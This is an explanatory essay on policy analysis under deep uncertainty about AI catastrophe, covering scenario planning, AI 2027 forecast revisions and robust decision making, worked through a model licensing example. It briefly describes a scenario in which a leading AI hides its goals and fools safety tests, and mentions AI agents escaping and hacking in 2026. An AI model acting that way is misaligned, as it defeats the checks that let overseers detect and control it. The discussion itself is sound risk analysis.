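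The officials in the licensing example can separate what the evidence proves from what to do. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* sets out a formal way to do this with one set of probabilities. A choice is "objectively rational" if it does at least as well as the alternative at every probability in the set, and "subjectively rational" if its worst average result is at least as good as the alternative's. The second standard ranks all the options, including any that the first leaves unranked. The officials can therefore avoid the paralysis that critics expect from ranges. Critics say such paralysis favours whatever policy is already in place, which here would probably be No rule, the option with the highest worst-case loss.

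Officials can reject some bad options even when the range is wide. If someone proposed a clumsier licensing scheme with losses of 450 and 20, it would do worse than the Staged rule at every probability, so all the officials could reject it without settling their dispute. A narrower range can also be enough to decide between the remaining options. If the officials agreed that the probability was between 2% and 10%, the Staged rule would have the lowest average loss throughout that range, and they would no longer need to choose among the four rules.

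## Building scenarios without forecasting

Officials who use a range of probabilities have to set its ends. If they can't agree on those either, they can describe several futures and ask how each policy would do in each one. A scenario is a coherent description of a possible future, with or without a probability. Pierre Wack and other planners at the oil company Shell made the method famous in the early 1970s, when they prepared managers for a sharp rise in oil prices before the crisis of 1973.

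### From a decision to a set of stories

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) sets out five futures for AI and explains how they were built.

Scenario work normally begins with a decision and a date. Officials choosing a licensing policy need to know how quickly other countries could copy a banned model, but they can ignore most of what AI might do to schools. The UK scenarios are meant for every department, so each department has to add its own decision afterwards.

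The writers then list the forces that could shape the outcome and keep those that are both important and hard to predict. The UK team kept six: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how secure and controllable it is, how widely people adopt it, how many jobs it displaces, and how far countries cooperate.

Each force becomes an axis between two plausible extremes. The first version, from 2023, had five axes, giving 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team checked all 40 pairs of outcomes from different axes and dropped the combinations that made no sense. A single impossible pair rules out eight combinations. Thirteen remained, and experts voted for the five they thought most varied and informative. The 2026 team kept this framework, made job losses a separate axis, and scored each new scenario from 1 to 5 on all six axes.

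Writers can also follow a single causal path, asking what would happen in the next few months, then in the months after that. This shows the order of events, which axes tend to hide, but it covers only one path.

Writers who check scenarios for consistency may throw out a future that is unfamiliar but consistent. The UK team generally assumes that people will use AI more as it becomes more capable. It accepts that laws or public distrust could prevent this, but none of its five stories combines very capable AI with low use. Five stories can cover only a few of the 15,625 combinations that six axes with five points each allow. Computers can search far more, as the next section explains.

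Finally, officials test their options against each story. The UK scenarios leave out any action by the UK government, so that officials can add their own. This table gives judgements of how the options in the licensing example would fare in three of the five scenarios.

| Scenario | No rule | Staged rule | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow Burn:** progress slows and defences mostly keep up | Does well | Adds a small cost | Gives up benefits for little protection |
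| **Open Frontier:** many countries have strong models that anyone can download | Attackers gain | Misses models released abroad | Misses them too, and may weaken defenders at home |
| **Take-Off:** the leading AI hides its goals and runs critical systems while the US and China race | Fails | Fails if the AI can fool the tests | Works only if other countries also stop |

The original licensing table gave the Staged rule a single loss of 400 if AI is dangerous. Judging from the stories, this figure seems to mix two very different cases, one where the tests detect a dangerous model and one where the model evades detection. Even if officials disagree about how likely Take-Off is, they could add safeguards that don't rely on tests.

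### What the stories are for

The UK scenarios are **exploratory**: they start from the present and describe what could happen. **Target-seeking** scenarios start from a future that people want and work back to the steps that would lead there. The Government Office for Science calls this backcasting and recommends it as one use of its scenarios.

Planners use worst-case scenarios to find conditions that would break a plan. The UK team suggests asking, for instance, what would happen if agreed safety checks failed because nobody can test a general intelligence in every possible use. Such a scenario can be valuable for testing a plan even if it is unlikely, but it makes a poor forecast. Climate researchers have argued for more than 20 years about how to keep these two uses separate.

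### The dispute over emissions scenarios

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions and declined to say which were more likely. The next year the IPCC used them to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100.

Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford, objected in *Nature* that policymakers couldn't judge the danger without knowing how likely warming of 5.8°C was. He argued that if the experts wouldn't estimate the probabilities, people who knew less would do it instead.

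Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakićenović, who had worked on the scenarios, replied in the same journal. They argued that natural scientists can get probabilities from repeated measurements, but that future emissions depend on choices people haven't made yet. They thought putting a probability on those choices would give a false impression of knowledge.

Schneider's prediction came true almost at once. In July 2001 Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper published a 90% range of 1.7 to 4.9°C for warming, calculated by treating the emissions scenarios as equally likely. The range therefore depends on how many high and low scenarios the scenario writers happened to include, even though equal weights look neutral.

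Smith and Stern (2011), in *Uncertainty in science and its role in climate policy*, take a position between these two. They think a probability should guide a decision only if the person who holds it believes it is robust. Scientists without such a probability may still be able to say whether the chance of an outcome is below, for example, half a percent. Smith and Stern also defend speculation if scientists label it clearly. Nobody can describe a world 5°C warmer in detail, but a minister who has never read any description of one may assume that adapting to it would be easy.

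Researchers later developed five "shared socioeconomic pathways", which describe different trends in population, economic growth, technology and cooperation. The basic pathways contain no new climate policy, and analysts add a climate target separately. This partly meets Grübler and Nakićenović's concern, because it separates the policy choice governments are studying from the background trends. The pathways still have no agreed probabilities.

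The sharpest argument has been about RCP8.5, the highest of four standard pathways for greenhouse gas concentrations published in 2011. Its designers meant it as a high-end case without climate policy, but many later studies called it "business as usual". In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters wrote in *Nature* that this label was misleading, partly because the pathway would need a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1% of the pathway's.

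Both points can be true, since emissions can follow a pathway for 15 years and then leave it. RCP8.5 is still useful for checking whether a sea wall would survive extreme warming. It is much less suitable as a baseline, because a government that compares its climate policy with an unlikely high-emissions future will overstate what the policy achieves.

The IPCC has since looked for other ways to report such possibilities. *The Use of Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty in the IPCC* (Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) describes how the IPCC has gradually made more room for policy-relevant findings in which scientists have less confidence, including unlikely outcomes with severe effects.

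### When readers supply the odds

The Government Office for Science also declines to say how likely its AI scenarios are. Readers who assign equal probabilities themselves will get different results depending on how they group the scenarios. Take-Off gets 20% if they weight all five scenarios equally, but 33% if they give equal weight to the team's three groups, in which progress slows, continues or takes off.

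Counting scenarios also gives an odd result when the set is revised. Two of the five scenarios from 2023 covered AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The 2026 team merged them because they overlapped, which cut the share of scenarios about this danger from 40% to 20%, even though AI had become much more capable in the meantime.

Officials could easily use these figures in the licensing decision. If they took either 20% or 33% as the chance that AI would be catastrophic without a rule, the Halt would have the lowest average loss. If the team had written 50 stories with only one Take-Off among them, the same reasoning would give 2%, and the Staged rule would have the lowest average loss.

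Leaving scenarios out is another way of assigning probabilities. When Britain's health department adapted the set for its own planning, it assumed AI would be highly capable and kept only the three scenarios that include this, so the two with slower progress had no effect on the result. That may well be sensible, but it is a judgement about likelihood, and colleagues can challenge it only if the department gives its reasons.

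Schneider was right that when scenarios come without probabilities, readers will guess their own. Scenario writers can limit the harm from these guesses without giving precise odds by saying which scenarios are meant as stress tests and whether they think any are too unlikely to change the decision.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known AI scenario, is a forecast in the form of a story. It follows a fictional company whose AI takes over more and more of the company's research. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. After writing an ending in which the race between developers continues, they added a more hopeful branch in which people slow the race. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

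AI 2027 has superhuman AI arrive in 2027 because that was judged the most likely single year, though the median forecasts were later. The most likely year and the median can differ a lot. If someone gives 2027 a 20% chance and spreads the other 80% thinly over the following decades, 2027 is the most likely year even though the event will probably come later. Many readers missed this distinction, and a note about it was added in November 2025.

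The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, has since moved its forecasts in both directions. After a revision at the end of 2025, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the group now expected AI to code on its own in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the group complained that news articles about the change contained substantial errors.

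The dates then moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect that a company will be able to replace its human researchers with AI in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They changed their minds mainly because of a report by the evaluator METR, from which they calculate that AI progress at Anthropic is about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large below 4%.

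The story also made checkable predictions. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and by July they had raised the figure to about 75%. The story predicted that AI would score 85% on a test of fixing real software bugs by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

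The grades depend partly on method. In February, averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, while averaging over categories gave 58% to 66%. Lifland and Kokotajlo were also grading their own predictions. Still, few scenario writers make predictions that readers can grade. By November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up research as much as the story had predicted it would five months later. None of this tests the story's two endings, which describe events set at dates that haven't arrived yet.

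### Other AI scenarios

International bodies and think tanks have mostly written sets of exploratory scenarios. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four for the OECD, ranging from stalled to accelerated progress and meant as a baseline for studying AI's effects. CFG's *The future of AI* offers five, ranging from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion and chosen partly for their variety.

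Fast AI progress has made parts of such scenario sets outdated. The UK team replaced a 2023 scenario called "AI Disappoints" with Slow Burn because it no longer thought AI could clearly disappoint by 2030. Even in Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code by then. The most extreme scenario, Take-Off, may also need revising. In it, AI outperforms human experts at almost every mental task from 2029, but Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If they are right, Take-Off is too slow to challenge anyone's plans.

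The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) is a target-seeking scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, make AI research public and delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* presents this plan as a recommendation, but tries to predict what would follow if governments adopted it. It argues that most proposals for AI policy look worse once somebody tries to write a detailed, believable story in which they succeed. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) adds that an abstract plan can contain contradictions that go unnoticed until somebody works through it step by step.

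The group's own plan shows how putting dates in a scenario can be useful. On the group's November forecast, AI could replace human researchers two years before the treaty in the story, so a reader can see that the timetable no longer works. Such a problem would be much harder to spot in a general call for international cooperation. The group now wants an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

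**Tabletop exercises** let people act out a scenario. In the game *Intelligence Rising*, players represent governments and AI companies and choose policies and research over several turns, while facilitators decide the outcomes. In 2024, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues reviewed 43 games. In these games, races between players often made the simulated world less stable, players reached international agreements but struggled to maintain them, and cybersecurity was critical.

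The game is for teaching and exploration, so the share of games that end in a treaty isn't the probability of a real one. Players respond to the rules the designers wrote, and they know that nobody will really die. The AI agents' escapes and hacking in the summer of 2026 fit what the facilitators saw about cybersecurity, but this is weak confirmation, since many people had warned of the same thing without running a game.

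### Five likely steps

A good story can seem more likely than it is. Suppose a path to catastrophe has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have. Every step is likely, but the chance of all five happening is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If 80% is instead each step's overall chance, whether or not the earlier steps happen, the chance of all five could be anything from 0 to 80%, depending on how the steps are related.

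Adding a step to a story can make it more persuasive but never more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance of both that break and a Soviet invasion of Poland, and their average was 0.47%. Both events together can't be more likely than the break alone, since the break has to happen in either case. But the invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

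A defender of a detailed scenario can reply that the outcome matters more than the exact path. Suppose that when any of the five steps fails, something else has the same effect half the time. The chance of passing each stage then rises from 80% to 90%, and the chance of reaching the outcome is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, although the chance of the exact story is still only 33%. Someone who dismisses AI catastrophe because one detailed account of it is unlikely has confused the probability of that account with the probability of the outcome.

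Sceptics can make the same reply, because there are also many paths to a safe outcome. The two camps in the 2023 project disagreed about whether extinction or survival required more things to happen. An analyst can test either view by asking what else could take the place of each step, with as much care for safe scenarios as for disastrous ones.

### Do scenarios reduce overconfidence?

Supporters of scenarios often say that working with them makes people less sure of a single future. The experimental evidence for this is mixed. Paul Schoemaker reported in 1993 that business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios, which should help because most people's ranges are too narrow. But scenarios that were too extreme to be believable could narrow the ranges instead.

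In a study published in 2015, Shardul Phadnis and colleagues asked freight transport experts to judge long-term infrastructure investments. Using several scenarios did not reliably make the experts less confident. Their opinion of an investment tended to rise or fall with how well it did in the scenario they had just used. They did become more interested in flexible investments, and this shift may matter more for policy than how confident they felt.

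The most worrying result is that imagining a future in detail can make it seem more likely. When the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked political experts to imagine different futures for countries such as Canada, their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes rose to a total of well over 100%. Open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were more prone to this, and the exercise didn't improve their accuracy. Analysts can catch the mistake by making people's probabilities add up to 100%, but only if they ask for probabilities.

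These experiments suggest that officials should read several contrasting scenarios rather than only one vivid story. None of the experiments covered catastrophic risk from AI, or followed real policies long enough to show whether using scenarios led to better policies.

### Planning before people agree

Sarma and colleagues think governments should treat AI forecasts much as defence planners treat possible wars. Military planners may disagree about how likely a conflict over Taiwan is, but they prepare for one anyway. Sarma and colleagues advise picking scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding, especially those that nobody has prepared for properly. They add that tools built for a hard scenario often work in easier ones, while planners who start with a mild scenario may be unprepared for a worse one.

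A recent debate shows why building scenarios without forecasting can work. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Ege Erdil puts the chance of AI surpassing every human expert through an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. They agreed that either figure is high enough to justify a serious plan.

The three criteria still require some judgment of probability. Calling a scenario plausible means its chance is above some minimum, and people who disagree about AI will also disagree about whether it is. Smith and Stern's suggestion helps because experts only have to say whether the chance is below a stated figure. The criteria also don't determine how much to spend on each scenario, and almost any budget could look justified if the scenario were frightening enough.

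The approach therefore works best for preparations that are cheap and useful in several futures. In the licensing example, the government could start training inspectors and learning how to track large computing centres, since both the Staged rule and the Halt would need these. The Halt itself is harder to justify this way, because it causes large losses if AI would have been safe. An official who wants it has to argue that the chance of danger is above the 14.3% threshold, or defend a decision rule that gives more weight to the worst case.

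## Stress-testing policies across many futures

Scenario writers can work through only a handful of futures, but a computer can test a policy against thousands. Researchers at RAND developed a procedure for this, called robust decision making (RDM), around 2000. Analysts simulate a policy in many futures, find the conditions in which it fails, and revise it. They look for a robust policy, one that does acceptably well by a stated measure across many plausible futures.

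RDM grew out of an argument about war games. In 1982, while a British force was sailing to retake the Falkland Islands from Argentina, sceptics at RAND challenged colleagues to predict the battle with their computer models of combat. The modellers declined, saying their models were for insight, not prediction, and the sceptics wondered what such insight was worth. In RDM, such models are useful because they can show which assumptions a plan depends on, even if they are too crude to predict a war.

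Most policy analysis starts with a forecast and then looks for the best response to it. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, warn that this leads to deadlock if people can't agree on the forecast and to overconfidence if they agree on a wrong one. Analysts using robust decision making (RDM) instead start with a plan and work out what would have to be true for it to fail. People with very different forecasts can do this together.

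### The procedure

An RDM study usually has six steps:

1. **Frame the decision.** The parties list the uncertainties they can't control, the policy levers they can, the relationships that link both to outcomes, and the measures of a good outcome. The relationships usually take the form of a computer model.
2. **Sample futures.** A future here is a set of assumptions, with one value for each uncertainty. If there are too many combinations to run, analysts choose a varied sample.
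3. **Run every policy in every future** and record how well it does.
4. **Find the conditions in which a policy fails.** This step is called scenario discovery, because the conditions can serve as scenarios.
5. **Revise the policy** to deal with those conditions, and test it again.
6. **Show the trade-offs** that remain, so that the officials can choose.

Analysts often go back to an earlier step, for example when a failure leads someone to suggest a new policy.

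### Thirty-six futures

The licensing example is small enough to work through by hand. There are three uncertainties:

- The probability that AI would prove catastrophic without a rule is 0.1%, 1%, 5% or 20%.
- The Staged rule averts 20%, 60% or 90% of the harm, which is 1,000 without a rule.
- The Staged rule costs 5, 10 or 40 if AI turns out to be safe.

This gives 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 futures. The original table assumed that the Staged rule averts 60% of the harm and costs 10. Losses under No rule and the Halt stay as they were.

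An option passes in a future if its average loss is within 15 of the lowest average loss. In a future where the probability is 5% and the Staged rule averts 60% of the harm at a cost of 10, the average losses are 50 for No rule, 29.5 for the Staged rule and 62 for the Halt. The Staged rule passes because its loss is the lowest, and No rule and the Halt fail because their losses are 20.5 and 32.5 higher.

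| Probability of catastrophe | No rule passes | Staged rule passes | Halt passes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% (9 futures) | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| 1% (9 futures) | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| 5% (9 futures) | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| 20% (9 futures) | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| **All 36 futures** | **23** | **23** | **9** |
| **Largest regret** | **176** | **124** | **59** |

The "No rule" policy and the Staged rule both pass 23 times, but their failures are very different. The "No rule" policy fails by at least 132 in every future where the probability is 20%. The Staged rule fails in some futures at every probability, but many of its failures are smaller.

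### Where the Staged rule fails

The Staged rule fails in 13 futures. In a real study with thousands of failures, nobody could spot the pattern by reading a list, so analysts often use the patient rule induction method (PRIM), which Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999.

PRIM treats each future as a point in a box that has one dimension for each uncertainty. It repeatedly cuts a slice off one side of the box, each time choosing the slice whose removal leaves the highest share of failures among the remaining futures. The method is called "patient" because the cuts are normally thin, so one poor cut does little damage. The cuts leave a smaller box that people can describe in words, such as "high cost and low probability".

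Two measures show how well a box describes the failures. **Coverage** is the share of all failures that are inside the box. **Density** is the share of futures inside the box that are failures. A large box tends to have high coverage but low density, because it also includes futures where the policy works.

| Box or boxes | Futures inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
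| Everything | 36 | 13 | 100% | 36% |
| Cost of 40 | 12 | 9 | 69% | 75% |
| Cost of 40, at most 60% averted | 8 | 7 | 54% | 88% |
| **A:** cost of 40, probability at most 1% | 6 | 6 | 46% | 100% |
| **B:** probability of 20%, at most 60% averted | 6 | 6 | 46% | 100% |
| A and B together | 12 | 12 | 92% | 100% |

PRIM can start by removing the futures where the rule costs 5, then those where it costs 10. That leaves the 12 futures with a cost of 40, nine of which are failures. Its next cut removes the futures where the rule averts 90% of the harm, which raises the density to 88%. Box A would have been better, but PRIM evaluates only one cut at a time. To reach box A, it would first have to remove the futures with a 20% probability, which alone raises the density to only 78%. The cuts here are also very coarse because each uncertainty has only three or four values. Analysts therefore look at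 several boxes and use their own judgement instead of accepting the last one PRIM produces.

The Staged rule fails for different reasons in boxes A and B. In A, it is an expensive precaution against a small danger, while in B it is too weak against a large one. The one failure outside both boxes has a probability of 5%, a cost of 40 and only 20% of the harm averted. An analyst can include it by replacing A with the wider "cost of 40" box. This raises coverage to 100% but lowers density to 81%, because the wider box also includes three futures where the rule works.

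Real models are harder to search. *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction* (Arzamasov, 2019) notes that PRIM may do badly when a model has many inputs and each run takes a lot of computation. Arzamasov instead trains a quick statistical model on a few real runs and uses it to label many more futures for PRIM. In his tests, this cut the simulation runs needed by 75% on average.

### Changing the rule

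Analysts can use the boxes to decide what to change. To deal with A, the government could set the regulator a deadline and let developers go ahead if the regulator misses it. Suppose this keeps the cost at 10 in the futures where it would have been 40. The Staged rule then passes in 30 futures, and its six remaining failures are all in B. The number of passes falls to 21 for No rule and eight for the Halt, even though their losses haven't changed, because the Staged rule now does better in some futures. The deadline might also let some dangerous AI systems through, and analysts would have to add that risk to their model before they could trust the improvement.

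Box B shows the need for better tests. If the tests always averted 90% of the harm and the deadline also worked, the Staged rule would pass in all 36 futures. It is easy to invent a policy this good on paper, so it is more useful to ask how much the better tests could cost. The combined rule would still pass in every future as long as its cost if AI is safe stayed below about 15.9. Officials can ask engineers whether tests that good are possible at that cost. They may not be possible at any cost if the AI can fool the tests, as it does in the UK's Take-Off scenario.

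The last step is to show what officials would have to believe to choose each option. If the Staged rule costs 10, its average loss is the lowest in these ranges:

| Share of harm averted | Staged rule is best when the probability is |
|---:|---|
| 20% | 4.8% to 6.7% |
| 60% | 1.6% to 14.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% to 100% |

The No rule option is best below each range, and the Halt is best above it. An official who puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% and another who puts it at 50% would both choose the Staged rule if they believed it would avert 90% of the harm. If they thought it would avert only 20%, both would choose the Halt. These two officials would learn more from a study of how well the tests work than from another survey about the probability of catastrophe.

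### Water and terrorism insurance

RDM has a longer record in water planning. In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in southern California, planned to meet growing demand by using 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water. The plan did not account for climate change. Starting in 2007, RAND helped the agency test the plan in 200 simulated cases, which varied the future climate, the agency's success in meeting its own targets, the price of imported water and other factors.

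The agency counted a case as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above its best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 cases. The model included six uncertainties, but Lempert and colleagues report that high costs came from a combination of three: at least 10% less rain and snow, at least 3% less of it soaking into the ground, and a larger than expected effect of climate change on imports. If only one or two of these happened, the plan should still do reasonably well.

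The agency then compared ways to strengthen the plan and chose to expand recycling and the storage of water from wet years, and to review the plan every five years. That reduced the number of high-cost cases from about 120 to 25. Adopting every proposed improvement at once would have removed almost all of them but been harder to carry out. RAND had no good cost figures for the alternatives, so it ranked them by difficulty. Lempert and colleagues say the work won support for the plan even among customers who doubted climate change. This is plausible, since nobody had to accept a climate forecast to see when the plan would fail, but it is RAND's own account of its work.

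RAND's study of terrorism insurance shows how a single hidden assumption can decide a result. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress passed a law under which the government shares insurers' losses from very large attacks. In 2007 Congress was debating whether to renew the law and wanted to know whether renewal would cost taxpayers money. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury said it would. Both assumed that without the law, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack.

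RAND's analysts tested thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain factors and varied the share of uninsured losses that Congress would pay from 0 to 100%. That share and the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses mattered most. At almost any level of compensation above zero, the law saved taxpayers money. Congress renewed it, though nobody can say how much the study contributed.

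Forecasts of AI catastrophe also depend on what governments will do later. An analyst could vary those later actions in the same way and check whether they change the choice between the Staged rule and the Halt.

### Energy and climate policy

David Robalino and Robert Lempert used an early form of RDM to ask whether governments should subsidise low-carbon technology as well as tax carbon. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs and simulated companies and other energy users that learn about new technologies from each other. They used a search algorithm to choose 1,611 varied futures. All of these matched the economic record from 1950 to 2000, but their emissions in the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten.

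The tax alone did best if climate damage was low and new technologies spread easily. Otherwise the tax and subsidy together did better. The combination also had fairly small regrets where it lost, while the tax alone had large ones. Robalino and Lempert then used a computer to search for plausible futures that would overturn this conclusion, and found none. Such a search is a useful check, but it covers only futures the model can produce.

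Using many models can reduce the dependence on a single one. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) assembled 100 versions of a climate-economy model from parts of published models. They worked out the best emissions policy for each version, then tested every policy in every version, which gave 10,000 combinations.

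The policy with the smallest maximum regret ended net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. Depending on the version, warming peaked at between 1.8 and 2.6°C, compared with 1.8 to 5°C across all the policies. The policy is strict because emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much carbon caused, on average, around four times as much regret as emitting the same amount too little. The largest regrets came from versions in which warming permanently slows economic growth, and economists disagree about whether it does.

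When Rennels and colleagues instead gave the versions equal probabilities and maximised average welfare, emissions reached zero nearly 30 years later. They conclude that averaging models leads to weaker policy than avoiding regret. But the policy with the smallest average regret also brought emissions to zero in 2050. If regret is a simple difference in welfare, minimising its equally weighted average is the same as maximising average welfare, so aversion to regret can't explain why these two policies differ. They more likely differ because Rennels and colleagues designed the averaging policy separately instead of choosing it from the 100 candidates.

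### When measures of robustness disagree

"Acceptably well across many futures" can mean several things, and in the licensing example the choice of meaning decides the result. These figures all come from the original 36 futures:

| Measure | No rule | Staged rule | Halt | Favours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Futures within 15 of the best | 23 | 23 | 9 | No rule or Staged rule |
| Futures in which it is the best | 18 | 12 | 6 | No rule |
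| Average regret | 40 | 20 | 37 | Staged rule |
| Largest regret | 176 | 124 | 59 | Halt |

The ranking also depends on the pass mark. If an option has to be within 5 of the best, the No rule option passes 21 times and the Staged rule 18. If it only has to be within 20, the Staged rule passes 25 times and the No rule option 23. An analyst could therefore get a preferred answer by choosing the measure after seeing the results.

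Matteo Giuliani and Andrea Castelletti also showed in 2016 that the same strategies can rank differently under different definitions of robustness. But Lempert and Myles Collins found in 2007 that three definitions led to similar strategies for a town that wants to release pollution into a lake without passing an unknown threshold beyond which the lake may never recover. The definitions were giving up some performance in the expected case to be less sensitive to assumptions, doing acceptably well in many futures, and keeping options open. The two regret measures in Rennels and colleagues' study also led to almost the same emissions path until 2050.

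The lake and the climate model allow many intermediate policies, such as slightly more or less pollution. The licensing example has only three policies, all very different, so a small change in the measure can move the choice from one extreme to another. Officials could reduce this problem by adding intermediate options. They should also choose the measure before they see any results, and report whether other measures would have changed the choice.

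### Probabilities by the back door

The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, doubt that counting the futures in which an option passes avoids probabilities altogether. They examine robust satisficing, the rule that RDM's developers tend to recommend. It favours options that do acceptably well over a wide range of futures. An analyst needs some way to measure ranges in order to say that one is wider than another. Counting each future once is mathematically the same as treating them all as equally likely.

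The licensing example has this problem. The four probabilities of catastrophe get equal weight, so their average is about 6.5%, although nobody argued for that figure. If the analyst adds nine futures in which the probability of catastrophe is 0.01%, the No rule policy passes 32 times and the Staged rule 29. If the probability in those nine futures is 10% instead, the Staged rule passes 29 times and the No rule policy stays at 23. Either addition breaks the tie, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI.

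In early work on robustness in the 1960s, Martin Starr proposed choosing the option that is best under the largest share of possible probability assignments, and he explicitly treated all the assignments as equally likely when measuring that share. Mogensen and Thorstad cite Savage's objection that anyone who puts probabilities on probabilities can average them into a single probability. RDM's supporters say they don't have such a probability.

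Mogensen and Thorstad also consider a reply for people who hold a set of probabilities. If none of them is the "correct" one, a measure of the set's size isn't a probability, because its members aren't rival possibilities of which exactly one is true. This reply might work for the chance of catastrophe, but it doesn't work for the other two uncertainties in the licensing example, because the Staged rule would in fact avert a particular share of the harm and have a particular cost. Mogensen and Thorstad think the objection is harder to escape when analysts count futures that differ in facts like these, as most RDM studies do.

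The objection is valid against counting the futures in which a policy passes, but it is much weaker against scenario discovery. With these three options, the Staged rule fails whenever it costs 40 and the probability is at most 1%. Adding futures can change a box's coverage and density, but it can't change those failures. Officials should therefore give more weight to the conditions in which a policy fails than to how often it passes.

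They will still need to judge likelihoods at the end, because they can know when a policy fails without knowing whether to worry about it. RDM's developers mostly accept this, and say the method is meant to reduce a complicated problem to a few trade-offs, not to pick the best strategy. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) similarly presents RDM and related methods as a way to repair conversations between experts, decision makers and the public.

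Mogensen and Thorstad also worry that a rule of accepting any policy that is good enough, read literally, could let officials choose one even if another would do better in every future. Analysts can fix this by first removing any policy that another beats in every future. RDM's lack of a track record is harder to fix. Many RDM studies concern decisions whose effects will take decades to appear, so there is little direct evidence that the method leads to better outcomes.

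### Info-gap analysis

Info-gap analysis, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, is another way to find policies that do well enough despite large errors. The analyst starts from a best estimate and calculates how wrong it could be before a policy stops meeting a stated requirement. The policy that tolerates the largest error is the most robust.

Suppose an option in the original licensing table is acceptable only if its average loss is within 15 of the best option's. Having no rule is acceptable at probabilities up to 4.1%, the Staged rule at probabilities up to 18.6%, and the Halt at 10% or more. If the best estimate is 5%, only the Staged rule is acceptable, and it remains so if the true probability is up to 13.6 percentage points higher. If the best estimate is 20%, only the Halt is acceptable, and it remains so if the true probability is up to 10 points lower.

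The main criticism, made for years by the mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, is that the method searches outwards from an estimate that is assumed to be poor. If the estimate is badly wrong, a policy can look robust because it does well near that estimate. In the example, the sceptics and the concerned camp would start from different estimates, and each would find its own preferred policy robust. Info-gap analysis suits problems where people trust an estimate to be roughly right but not exact, such as the strength of a bridge. RDM is the better choice for AI catastrophe because it searches more widely.

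### Uses on AI so far

People have proposed using RDM on AI governance since at least 2023. In August 2026 one of them still knew of nobody doing it, though RAND had applied RDM to AI policy more broadly in a study of automation published more than a year earlier.

*Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025) modelled how governments could encourage economic growth without making inequality much worse. The model distinguishes between machines taking over people's tasks and machines getting better at tasks they already do. Sytsma tested 81 packages of incentives and disincentives in thousands of futures, which differed in how fast automation spreads, how much it raises productivity and how closely tasks depend on one another. All the best packages strongly rewarded improvements to existing automation, whatever the government's goal. Whether to encourage new automation as well depended mainly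 on how hard new tasks are to automate and how quickly automation spreads by itself.

This is a full RDM model, but of growth and inequality, not catastrophe. It also shows that the philosophers' worry applies in practice. Sytsma defines robustness as the probability of achieving the desired outcome across the simulated futures, which is a real probability only if the sample reflects how likely each future is.

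No RDM model of AI catastrophe seems to have been published, though a government or company could have a private one. The closest work relies on people's judgement of how policies would do in a few scenarios. UK departments have used the Government Office for Science's AI scenarios in this way. CFG's *AI Preparedness* did it more formally for Europe. Evaluators judged more than forty policy options on urgency, political realism, difficulty and how well they would do in five futures, from a plateau in AI progress to a takeoff. They kept twenty, including research on AI safety, better cyber defence and a single European capital market.

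This screening takes little effort, and anyone can follow it. But it tends to reject policies that matter enormously in one future and do harm in the others. A Halt would probably fail the screen because it would be a mistake if progress slowed. In the licensing example, a Halt passes in only nine of the 36 futures but has the smallest maximum regret of the three options. CFG says it preferred robust and realistic options to those that suit only one scenario, so its list is a good guide to what to do first but not to emergency measures.

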